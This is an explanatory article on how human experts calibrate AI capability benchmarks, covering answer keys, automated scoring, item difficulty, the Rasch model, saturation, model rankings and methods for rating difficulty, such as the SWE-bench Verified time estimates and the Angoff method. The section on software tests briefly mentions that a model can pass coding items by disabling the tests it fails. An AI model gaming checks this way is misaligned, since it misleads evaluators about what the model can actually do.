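# Human expert calibration of AI capability benchmarks and what it adds to automated scoring

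## Benchmark scores, difficulty and calibration

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to AI systems to measure some ability, together with a rule for marking the responses. The result is usually one number, the percentage of questions a system got right. Developers use such numbers to compare models, and outside testers use them to judge risks, such as how much a model might help someone attempting a cyberattack. Expert calibration brings human specialists into the process, to find out how hard the questions are for people and whether the marking is correct. The percentage alone leaves both open. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), makes the basic point: a human comparison helps testers tell whether 10% is a strong result or a poor one. (The Network is a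 grouping of nine countries and the European Union.)

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. It treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is "multi-step mathematical reasoning", the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the reference answer. A model's percentage score describes its performance on the task, as measured by the metric. Drawing conclusions about the phenomenon, which is usually what people want to know about, takes further evidence. Only 32.4% of the benchmarks in the review came with a comparison to human performance.

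The field's terms are still loosely defined. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the US standards agency NIST asked the public which common terms needed standard definitions. The terms below are in ordinary use, but other writers sometimes define them differently.

### How a benchmark is built and marked

Each question or task in a benchmark is called an item. The answer key holds the reference answer for each item or, for programming tasks, the tests that a correct program must pass.

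Writing items and an answer key can be a lot of work. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) assembled 50 items in theoretical physics. They asked specialists for problems close to current research, with known answers that were easy to verify, hard to guess and impossible to look up. These requirements are hard to meet together because physicists normally want to publish good new results, and published answers can be looked up. Many contributors therefore modified a calculation from one of their recent papers. One item is based on a published calculation about black holes in a five-dimensional spacetime, but the solver must find a number called the Page time in four dimensions. This requires redoing the calculation, because the published answer doesn't help in guessing the new one.

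Physicists often write their answers as formulas, which can take many equivalent forms. Chandra and colleagues decided against using a language model to compare them because it would add errors of its own, so they changed the questions to have numerical answers. One item originally asked for the rate at which axions (hypothetical particles) convert to photons inside a solid. The final version specifies the refractive index, the axion's speed and a few other quantities, and asks for the rate at two axion masses. The best system they tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 98% (49 of 50 items).

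Marking of this sort, which follows a set procedure with no person judging each answer, is automated scoring. The most common procedure is exact match, which accepts a response only if it agrees with the key. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% used it for at least some items. Exact match needs few resources and gives the same result every time, but a right answer in an unexpected form can score zero, and looser rules don't always fix this. One item in PHYBench, another physics benchmark, describes three balls held together by a rope with a fourth resting on top, and asks for the tension in the rope in terms of each ball's weight P. A model answered P/(3√6), which equals the key's √6P/18 (multiply the top and bottom by √6). Ansari, Sun and colleagues found in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) that PHYBench's marker, which scores a formula by its edit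 distance from the key, gave this answer no credit.

Software tests usually mark programming items by running the model's program on inputs with known correct outputs and checking whether its outputs match. Two very different programs can both pass, which mostly avoids the problem of equivalent forms. However, the tests cover only the cases their writers thought to include, and a model with access to the testing environment can sometimes pass by disabling the tests it fails.

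Essays and long explanations have no single correct wording and can't be tested by running them as code. Benchmark builders often have a second language model mark them, giving it the item, the response, and either a reference answer or a rubric (a set of scoring levels with explicit criteria, written with help from specialists). Bean and colleagues found this kind of grader in 17.1% of benchmarks and human ratings in 13.0%, with some overlap because a benchmark can use several scoring methods. Much of the appeal of a language model is that it will probably recognise that P/(3√6) and √6P/18 are equal. It can also make errors that a total score hides, so the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking its verdicts against human judgements on a representative sample.

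A benchmark score also depends on how testers combine repeated attempts, which they often allow because models give different answers to the same question on different runs. Ansari and colleagues report both mean@4, the average accuracy over four attempts, and pass@4, the share of items that the model solved at least once in four attempts. An item that the model gets right once in four tries adds a quarter of a mark to mean@4 and a full mark to pass@4. On 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of questions written by specialists, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a mean@4 of 47.28% and a pass@4 of 55.94%, before any correction of the questions or the marking. Mean@4 is the better guide for a user who takes the first answer, while pass@4 suits someone who can check four answers and keep the good one.

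### Human difficulty and model difficulty

A percentage score counts every item equally, so two rather different systems could both score 60%, one by solving all the easier items and the other by solving a mix of easy and hard ones. Telling them apart requires some idea of how hard each item is, and for whom.

Human difficulty is how hard an item is for a stated group of people, and it can differ greatly between groups. GPQA (Rein et al., 2024) is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who held or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Highly skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, even though they spent more than half an hour per question on average and could search the whole web. Each question has four options, so blind guessing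 would score 25%.

Model difficulty is how hard an item is for AI systems, estimated from which of them solve it. It partly matches human difficulty. *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, grouped 200 puzzles by how many of three human judgements were correct. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized model, solved 46.8% of the puzzles where all three judgements were right and 17.8% of the 43 where all three were wrong. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, solved 72.5% of those 43. The researchers went through them by hand and could not find a single cause.

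*Estimating Problem Difficulty Without Ground Truth Using Large Language Model Comparisons* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2025) sorts measures of difficulty into four types, according to who supplies them and whether they are based on judgement or performance.

| | Judgement | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| People | An expert's label, such as "hard" or 7 out of 10 | The success rate or solving time of people who attempted the item |
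| Language models | A model's verdict on which of two items is harder | Which models solve the item |

The top row matters most for expert calibration. A difficulty rating is an expert's judgement of how hard an item is, and the expert need not have solved it. A human baseline is a measurement of how people did when they attempted the same items. Readers can easily mistake a rating for a baseline, especially when the rating is given in units of time. Chandra and colleagues write that a world expert could solve one of their typical items in about a day or less. For the Page time item, this figure is based on actual work, because a co-author of the earlier black-hole paper spent about a day adapting the calculation. Chandra and colleagues also estimate that the few other people with the right background would have needed several days before modern AI agents existed.

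Question writers' estimates of difficulty can be wrong. GPQA's writers labelled their questions by level, from hard undergraduate to expert. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* used the results of 22 language models to estimate the difficulty of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, and found only a weak relation to the writers' labels. It suggests that people and models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people. Results from people who attempted the questions could settle which explanation is right, but more labels from the same writers would not.

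### The logistic curve

A single formula does much of the work of joining difficulty to scores. Give each test-taker a number for ability and each item a number for difficulty, on the same scale. Then

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

where e is the constant 2.718…. Only the gap between ability and difficulty enters the formula. When the gap is 0, e^0 is 1 and the probability is 1/2, or 50%. When ability exceeds difficulty by 1, e^−1 is about 0.368, and 1/1.368 comes to 73%. A gap of 2 gives 1/1.135, or 88%. If the item is harder than the test-taker is able, the figures mirror these: 27% for a gap of −1 and 12% for a gap of −2.

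An item's difficulty is the ability at which success and failure are equally likely. Each point by which ability exceeds difficulty multiplies the odds of success by e, so the odds rise from even to about 2.7 to 1 at one point and about 7.4 to 1 at two. The percentage chance of success rises less with each point because it can't pass 100.

This is the Rasch model, or one-parameter logistic model, the simplest of a family of statistical methods called item response theory. It was developed for testing people. *Representing Visual Evidence for Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) uses difficulties estimated with the model from students' exam records, which range from about −2.91 to 1.96. A student with an ability of 0 on that scale would have a 95% chance of answering the easiest question correctly and a 12% chance for the hardest. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun,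 Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to language models instead of students.

Sun and colleagues object to the simpler method of counting how many models fail each item, because the count ignores how capable those models are. An item that half the models fail may be quite easy if the models are weak, but not if they are strong.

Scores depend in the same way on the mix of items. Take a model with an ability of 1 and a benchmark of ten items. If eight items have a difficulty of −1, one has 0 and one has 1, the formula predicts a score of about 83%. If eight have a difficulty of 1, one has 0 and one has −1, the prediction for the very same model is about 56%. (Multiple-choice items need an extra term for lucky guesses, since the plain curve falls towards zero and a guesser's success rate doesn't.)

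The formula doesn't fix the zero of the scale, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. If researchers estimate an item's difficulty at 1.3 from models' responses alone, they can tell how hard it is relative to the other items, but not whether a schoolchild could do it or only a professor could.

### Two senses of "calibration"

For people who work with measuring instruments, calibration means tying a scale to something outside it. The JCGM, the international committee responsible for the vocabulary of measurement, defines it as a two-step operation. The first step relates an instrument's readings to standards of known value, including the uncertainties in both. The second uses that relation to convert later readings into measurement results. For example, someone who has noted the level of an unmarked thermometer in melting ice and in boiling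 water can then use it to measure the temperature of a bath.

Expert calibration is calibration in this sense. The benchmark score is the reading, and the standard is a measure of human performance, such as the success rate of physicists with doctorates or the hours an experienced programmer needs. Human performance varies much more than the temperature of melting ice, so the uncertainties in the JCGM definition matter here.

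Educational testers use "calibration" in related senses. The NCME, the American professional body for educational measurement, uses the word in its glossary for relating the scores on two tests so that they have the same relative meaning for a group of test-takers, and also for estimating the parameters of items, such as the difficulties in the formula above. The testing company ETS warns in its *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms* that the meaning depends on the context. A tester would call it calibration to fit the logistic curve to the responses of 20 language models, but the scale has no human meaning until it includes ratings or results from people.

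AI researchers often use "calibration" to mean something else, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right, which is the subject of *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026). If a model is well calibrated in this sense, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had a version of GPT-5.6 Sol choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and then state a probability for each. The average stated probability was 0.617, but the success rate was only 0.103. The model was much too confident, but this result doesn't establish how hard the conjectures are for a mathematician, which is the concern of expert calibration.

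### What experts can supply

The quickest thing to get from a specialist is a rating, such as whether one item is harder than another or whether a good second-year student could solve it. A few specialists can use such ratings to roughly rank a long list of items by human difficulty.

Having specialists attempt the items takes much more of their time than asking them what people can do, but it records what some of them actually did. Specialists can also check the marking by reading the items for gaps, deriving the answers afresh and looking at the responses that the marker rejected. Ansari and colleagues asked physicists to do this and to decide in each case whether the model, the marker or the benchmark's materials were at fault.

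In practice these jobs overlap. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, GPQA Diamond keeps only questions that two specialists independently answered correctly and that most people from other fields got wrong. Those attempts give some indication of difficulty, and the specialists' agreement with the answer key is also some evidence that the key is right. A faulty item that slips through can lower both the human baseline and the models' scores.

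## What an automated score leaves open

Anchoring benchmark scores to known levels of human performance takes a lot of specialists' time. The case for it rests mostly on criticisms of the plain percentage score. A human baseline addresses some of these criticisms well. Others require a different kind of expert help, and a few matter little if the goal is only to compare models.

### A percentage has no unit

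A percentage point represents a different amount on each benchmark, because it is one in a hundred of the items that the benchmark's builders chose. GPT-4o scored 2.7% on Humanity's Last Exam in early 2025, partly because, as the University of Sydney (2026) explains, the organisers rejected any question that leading models could already answer.

The score also depends on the harness, the software that presents the tasks to the model. ARC Prize, which builds reasoning benchmarks, published two results for GPT-6 Astra on the same benchmark. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's.

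A percentage point represents a larger gain in ability near the top of the scale than in the middle, because the logistic curve relating ability to score flattens towards the top. If all the items have the same difficulty, going from 85% to 95% takes about three times as large a gain in ability as going from 50% to 60%.

A human baseline gives readers something to compare a percentage score with, but it can't correct for the harness, so testers still have to report which harness they used.

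### Two models with the same total

Here is an invented example. Specialists have sorted a benchmark's 100 items by difficulty, and two models each get 62 right.

| | Easy (40 items) | Medium (30 items) | Hard (30 items) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 38 (95%) | 21 (70%) | 3 (10%) | 62 |
| Model B | 30 (75%) | 18 (60%) | 14 (47%) | 62 |

Model A answers nearly all the easy items correctly but fails almost all the hard ones. Model B misses a quarter of the easy items but solves nearly half of the hard ones. A firm that wants routine questions answered should probably choose A. Someone checking whether a model could help with a dangerous task that only experts can do should worry more about B. The gap on the hard items is about three and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to luck.

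The Rasch model would rate A and B as equally able, because it estimates ability from the total score alone when every test-taker attempts the same items. It also assumes that moving from easy to hard items divides every test-taker's odds of success by the same factor. A's odds fall from 19:1 to 1:9, a factor of 171, while B's fall by a factor of only about 3.4, so no single set of difficulties fits both.

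The mix of items can even change which model ranks first. Suppose A and B each keep their own success rates at every difficulty level. On a benchmark with 60 easy, 30 medium and 10 hard items, A would score 79 and B about 68. With 20 easy, 30 medium and 50 hard items, A would score 45 and B about 56.

This problem takes little work to fix, since the table requires only difficulty ratings and nobody has to sit the test. But the ratings have to be good, and they don't explain B's odd profile. B might make careless mistakes, it might have seen some of the hard items in training, or the items specialists find hard might not be especially hard for B.

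### What the items stand for

A breakdown by difficulty still describes performance only on these items. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that benchmarks presented as tests of general ability cannot support that claim, because any benchmark is finite and specific. They compare these benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to hold everything in the world but has a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

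Bean and colleagues looked at how benchmark builders deal with this. A keyword search cut 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024, to 2,189. A language model screened those down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read them and kept 445. For each one, a reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about what the benchmark was for, where its items came from, how the builders scored it and what they concluded.

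Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability. Most (78.2%) defined the ability, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts, such as "harmlessness". Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the other papers often can't tell whether a two-point lead is more than noise.

These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also doesn't cover the newest benchmarks, whose builders may have done better or worse.

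An example from Bean and colleagues shows why a human baseline isn't enough here. Students sit AIME, an American mathematics competition, without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A language model's score on AIME questions therefore wouldn't predict how it does with larger numbers. A student who does well on AIME can almost certainly multiply two long numbers on paper, but a model with the same score may not be able to. People rely on such links between skills whenever they read an exam result, so the human comparison could make the model's score more misleading by encouraging them to assume that the model has the other skills that usually come with it.

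### Right answers from bad reasoning

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, but the same method wrongly turns 26/63 into 2/3. Exact-match scoring gives the first answer full marks regardless of how the pupil reached it.

Multiple-choice scores don't separate knowledge from lucky guesses. A model that knows the answers to half of GPQA's questions and guesses at random on the rest would score 62.5% on average, close to the specialists' 65%. Developers had described a GPQA score of 87% as "graduate-level reasoning", but Stanford researcher Anka Reuel argues in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* (2025) that the benchmark's multiple-choice questions don't test reasoning at all. Even with open questions, it can be hard to separate reasoning from knowledge. Bean and colleagues suggest testing the relevant knowledge directly and adjusting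 the scores for it.

Measuring how people do on the items won't help much in telling whether a model reached a right answer by a sound method, since people guess too. Specialists would have to read the model's working, which is slow, and the written working doesn't always match how the model reached the answer. Whether that's worth the trouble depends on the use. Someone who can easily check each answer may not care how the model got it. The method matters much more to someone who wants to predict performance on new problems, where a faulty method may stop giving right answers.

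### Saturation

Benchmarks also become less useful over time. A speaker on Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI Benchmarks Doomed?* estimated that most stay useful for months, and really good ones for a year or two.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems reachable. Their saturation index is e^(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the gap's standard error. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise and close to 0 when it is large. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, which they count as high, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or above.

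The count depends heavily on how the index handles benchmark size. A standard error normally shrinks as the number of items grows, and a few of the benchmarks are very large, so Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of items to keep size from dominating the results. For example, if the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 85% on a benchmark of 400 items, treating it as 20 items gives an index of about 0.80, which is high, while using all 400 would give about 0.01.

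When Akhtar and colleagues checked this using the full number of items, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, out of five, but the order from most to least saturated hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92). The ordering is therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half are saturated. They also report that larger benchmarks are less saturated, but the formula partly guarantees this result.

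Benchmarks with private test sets did no better than public ones, though only four of the 60 were private. Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age. This is weak evidence that expert effort makes a benchmark last longer, because the groups also differ in age.

The index can be high even when all the scores are low. If five models are bunched at 30% and specialists score 90%, the models have plenty left to learn. If the models are bunched at 95%, they may have mastered the task, and some of the remaining failures may be errors in the answer key. A human baseline would help tell these cases apart, but Akhtar and colleagues leave baselines out of their definition because good ones are often unavailable. Even with a baseline, separating the five models from each other would take more items or harder ones.

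### Who can write harder items

Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that harder items require people who are harder to find. An item separates models best when its difficulty is close to their ability, and it can't separate them if they all solve it or all fail it. A standard measure of how well an item separates test-takers of similar ability is p(1 − p), where p is their chance of success. On a logistic curve, this is 0.25 when the chances are even, about 0.10 when ability exceeds difficulty by 2, and about 0.02 when it exceeds it by 4. As models improve, the easy items stop being informative, and benchmarks have to rely mostly on the hardest ones.

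Replacing those items takes someone with deep knowledge of the field, an understanding of how models fail, and some skill at designing tests. Few people have all three, and hiring more ordinary question writers would mostly produce easy and medium items. Marking also gets harder, because specialists may disagree about the right answer to a question at the edge of their field, and several may have to settle it together. Esposito and Zhang therefore assume that the cost of an item rises faster and faster with its difficulty.

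The evidence is pay data for over 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance on micro1, a platform that supplies professionals for AI training and evaluation. They typically earned more per hour there than in their main jobs. This premium was about 28 percentage points larger for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest, after allowing for field, credentials and experience. That fits the claim that the necessary judgement is scarce. But the data come from a single platform and cover evaluation and training tasks in general, so they don't measure what a benchmark item costs to write.

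A bigger weakness is that the model assigns each item the same difficulty for people and AI systems. If some tasks are easy for people and hard for AI systems, ordinary people could write useful items fairly cheaply. The argument is stronger for benchmarks of expert knowledge, where the items have to be hard for people as well. But expert effort doesn't guarantee that even these benchmarks will stay hard for AI systems for long, as GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on TheoPhysEval shows.

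### When a ranking is enough

Much of this matters less if the only question is which model is better. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt is the best-known defender of this view, though Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes him as believing that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable. The main claim of his book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, is that benchmarks are chiefly useful for ranking models. In an essay of the same name for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he explains that rankings often carry over from one dataset to another, but scores don't.

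The best evidence comes from image recognition. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was the field's main benchmark in the 2010s. In *Compass and certificate*, Sanmi Koyejo recounts how Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set in 2019. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it, but the models stayed in almost the same order. *ImageNot* (2024) went further, using a dataset designed to be very different from ImageNet. The main model designs of the period, trained on it from scratch, ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

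However, a ranking doesn't show why the scores fell. Shankar and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, had five trained people label images from both test sets. The people did equally well on the old and new images, while every model did worse on the new ones. This human baseline suggests that the new images weren't simply harder for everyone, which the model scores alone couldn't have shown.

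Hardt accepts that rankings of language models are less reliable. Developers train them on different and often secret data, some of it much closer to a given test than the rest. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) shows that these differences distort comparisons even when nobody has leaked the test questions.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, measured how far benchmark rankings disagree, using 61 models and 24 benchmarks. The average agreement between two benchmarks, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.52. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order on average, where chance would give 50%. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark before testing it, and average tau rose to 0.76, or about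 88% of pairs.

That is a large improvement, but none of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The method also measures what a model could do after preparation, while most users don't prepare the models they use. Saturation makes rankings less reliable, as well as scores. When Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, their headline scores differed only slightly and, as Nathan Lambert says in *Lecture 12*, the differences did not show which to use.

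A ranking that holds up is enough for a developer choosing between two training methods, or a researcher checking whether a new idea beats an old one. Koyejo compares this use to a compass, which only has to point the right way. A mistake usually wastes some of the team's work, so paying specialists to take the test would be hard to justify.

A hospital deciding whether to let a model read scans needs more than a ranking, because the best of five models may still not be good enough. A regulator may need to know whether a model is capable enough in biology to require restrictions, and even the lowest-ranked model might be. These decisions depend on an absolute level of performance, which Koyejo compares to a certificate. The hospital can run a pilot first, but a regulator often can't, and developers may train their models to pass whatever test the regulator chooses.

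## How experts are asked to rate difficulty

An absolute standard for a benchmark requires a measure of how hard its items are for people, and difficulty ratings are the easiest to collect. The wording of the question experts are asked matters because "hard" can mean that few people would succeed or that success would take a long time. Adding up a thousand long numbers by hand is hard only in the second sense. Benchmark builders and educational testers have tried several kinds of question, and each produces a different kind of number.

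### Levels on a described scale

In the simplest format, the expert reads an item, usually along with its solution, and assigns it a level, such as "undergraduate" or 4 out of 5. The levels rank items by difficulty but don't show how much harder one is than another. The step from level 3 to level 4 may be much larger than the step from 2 to 3, so an average level doesn't mean much.

Short labels are open to interpretation, and their meaning can change. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, which sorts them into tiers. In 2025, Epoch AI described Tier 3 as roughly research level. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reserves that phrase for Tier 4, a smaller set of exceptionally difficult problems, and describes the hardest Tier 3 problems as suitable for an advanced graduate student. Someone reading that a model had solved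 a Tier 3 problem would draw a different conclusion from each description.

Problems within a tier can also differ a lot in difficulty. Epoch AI tested the model o4-mini on 23 FrontierMath problems, then used its success rate in each tier to estimate its score on the full benchmark. The estimate was about 37%, but the measured score was 19%. Epoch AI suspects that the Tier 1 and Tier 2 problems in the small set were easy for their tiers. Chance may also have contributed, since the set had only seven problems from those two tiers and they carried 60% of the weight.

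A written rubric can make the levels more definite. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* gives a good example for a separate collection of unsolved problems, although the levels there measure a problem's importance instead of its difficulty. A "moderately interesting" problem must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it, which anyone can check against the literature. A "breakthrough" is a result that the median mathematician would want to know about even if it were outside their area. Raters still have to use their own judgment for this level, but they are all imagining the same person's reaction. When more than one level seemed plausible, Epoch AI chose the lower one, so any errors probably lean towards understating importance.

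Even a single careful rater can be useful. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, rates each year's olympiad problems on his Math Olympiad Hardness Scale. AI systems solved five of the six problems at the 2025 olympiad. Epoch AI used Chen's ratings to argue that this result revealed little, because the five were no harder than problems AI systems could already solve and the sixth was much harder than anything they had solved by then. Epoch AI has also combined Chen's ratings with a coarser scale for mathematics contests, to rank olympiad problems and the easier AIME questions together. But if Chen misjudges some type of problem, there is no second rater to catch the error.

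*Estimating Item Difficulty with Large Language Models as Experts* (Kolesnikova, Fedyanin and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which human raters sorted test items into five difficulty categories and got 65% right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

### Separate ratings for parts of the work

FrontierMath problems also have three more detailed ratings. Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* describes them, drawing on posts by the Epoch AI mathematician Elliot Glazer:

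- Background is the level of mathematical knowledge required, from an advanced high-school student's up to that of a research specialist.
- Creativity is the number of hours an expert would need to find the key ideas.
- Execution is the number of hours needed to compute the answer once the expert has those ideas.

Separate ratings are useful because people and models may struggle with different parts of a problem. Suppose two problems would each take an expert ten hours. One takes nine hours to find the idea and one to do the calculation, and the other takes the reverse. A single time estimate would make them look equally hard, but a model that can run code might finish the second in minutes. Epoch AI also used the background ratings to pick out problems that need no more than undergraduate knowledge. These allow a fairer comparison of reasoning between people and models, because models are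 trained on far more text than people have read. Only 8 of the 23 problems in the small set qualified, which is too few for a precise comparison.

The ratings describe the solution the expert has in mind, but a model may find a different one. Glazer reported in late 2024 that about 10% of the problems models had solved were in Tier 3, but that most of those solutions relied on heuristic shortcuts. In those cases, a high creativity rating is a poor guide to what the model did. Models found these shortcuts even though reviewers had checked the problems for ways to guess the answer or skip the real work (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024, *FrontierMath*).

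The same reviewers were supposed to check both answers and difficulty ratings. Second reviews of a random sample in 2024 suggested that about 1 problem in 20 had an error. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June 2026 revision dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Reviewers are unlikely to have worked through all of those in full, so some difficulty ratings probably come from reading a problem and its solution without solving it. An estimate of the hours needed to solve a faulty problem may also be wrong for the corrected version.

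### Estimates of time

An advantage of time estimates is that everyone knows what an hour is. The best-known example comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark that tests whether models can fix real problems in Python software. For each item, the model gets a user's report of a bug or missing feature and the code as it was at the time. A correct fix must pass tests that the model isn't shown.

Many of the original SWE-bench items were vague or had unfair tests, so OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of them (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Three developers judged each item separately. They read the report, the fix that the software's maintainers had accepted, and the tests. After judging whether the item was clear and fair, they estimated how long the work would take an experienced engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. If the report was ambiguous, they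 were to assume that someone had clarified it.

The time bands below and their descriptions are from OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*. The other figures are from *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) and cover the 500 items that OpenAI kept.

| Estimated time | Description given to raters | Share of items | Average lines of code changed |
|---|---|---|---|
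| Under 15 minutes | A trivial change | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | A small change that needs some thought | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | Rewriting much of a function, or editing several files | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | An obscure problem that needs a lot of research and over 100 changed lines | 3 items | Not given |

Brand and Denain treat the correlation between estimated time and length of fix as support for the estimates, although a one-line fix can take all day to find. The raters could also see the fix, and the description of the top band mentions the number of lines, so some of the correlation comes from how the ratings were collected.

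The estimates also assume that the engineer solves the problem, though OpenAI expected that a typical engineer would sometimes fail. In the only check on real engineers that Brand and Denain mention, the evaluation group METR had engineers fix four of the items rated under 15 minutes, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four items can't settle much, and the engineers may not have known the code as well as the form assumes.

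Screening also changed the mix of items. Raters estimated that 22% of the 1,699 items would take over an hour, but only 45 of these made it into the final 500, even though OpenAI kept as many of the long ones as it could. This implies that roughly one in eight of the long items passed the screening, compared with more than a third of the short ones. Long tasks are probably harder to describe completely and test fairly, which may explain the difference. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about work that takes more than an hour, and a score for the top band would rest on three items.

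SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's name for the 500 items, became a standard measure of coding ability, but OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the decision. Engineers re-examined 138 items that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Three raters had passed each of those items. OpenAI also found signs that all the leading models it checked had seen some of the items or their fixes in training. The raters' estimates of how long an item would take don't reflect its difficulty for a model that remembers the fix.

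OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, but later withdrew that recommendation too, after an audit found that about 30% of the benchmark's items were broken. OpenAI describes the audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that leaderboards deserve trust only if their owners publish the results of such audits and a second score on any cleaner subset.

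Time estimates are even less reliable when nobody has solved the item. For the unsolved problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the contributing mathematicians guessed how long the best-placed person would need to work full time on each one to have a 50% chance of solving it. This wording improves on the SWE-bench form by allowing for failure. The guesses ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, and the mathematicians warned that they might be no better than noise. They also estimated how many people had seriously tried each problem, from 2–4 up to 50–100. This number measures difficulty less directly but is probably easier to estimate accurately.

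### The Angoff method

An expert can also estimate what share of a defined group would succeed. Educational testers use such estimates to set pass marks. In the Angoff method, named after the American psychologist William Angoff, a panel of judges first agrees on a description of a just-qualified candidate, such as a new doctor who is barely safe to practise. Each judge then estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each test item correctly. Picturing a hundred such candidates and estimating how many would get the item right can help. Each judge's probabilities add up to the candidate's expected score, and the average of these scores across the judges becomes the pass mark.

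Say a test has five items, and the judges' average probabilities are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The expected score is

0.9 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 2.8

out of 5, or 56%.

If a model gets three of the five items right, its score of 60% is slightly higher than the judges expect of a just-qualified person on average. This doesn't mean that the model beat 60% of candidates or that it matches a typical practitioner, who should score well above the minimum. The total also doesn't show which items the model solved.

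Luck strongly affects a score on only five items. If the answers are independent, a just-qualified candidate would get three or more right about 63% of the time, so the model's result is unremarkable. On a 500-item test with the same mix, the same candidate would reach 60% only about 2% of the time. If the judges' probabilities are right, a model's score of 60% on that test would be good evidence that it does better than the minimum on items like these.

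That condition is hard to meet. If real just-qualified candidates have a chance of success 0.1 higher on every item than the judges estimated, their expected score is 3.3 out of 5, or 66%. The model then falls short of the standard it seemed to have passed, and testing it on more items wouldn't reveal the mistake.

### How accurate the judgements are

Educational researchers have compared experts' judgements of difficulty with real candidates' results for decades. They usually report a correlation, which is 1 if the judged and actual difficulties lie on a straight rising line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The results vary widely across the literature that Kolesnikova and colleagues summarise.

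When judges estimated the share of all test-takers who would succeed, their averaged estimates correlated with the real shares at 0.72 to 0.83 in one study and 0.78 in another. In a third study, individual judges' correlations ranged from about 0.40 to 0.85. Correlations for another group of judges stayed below 0.50 despite extensive training.

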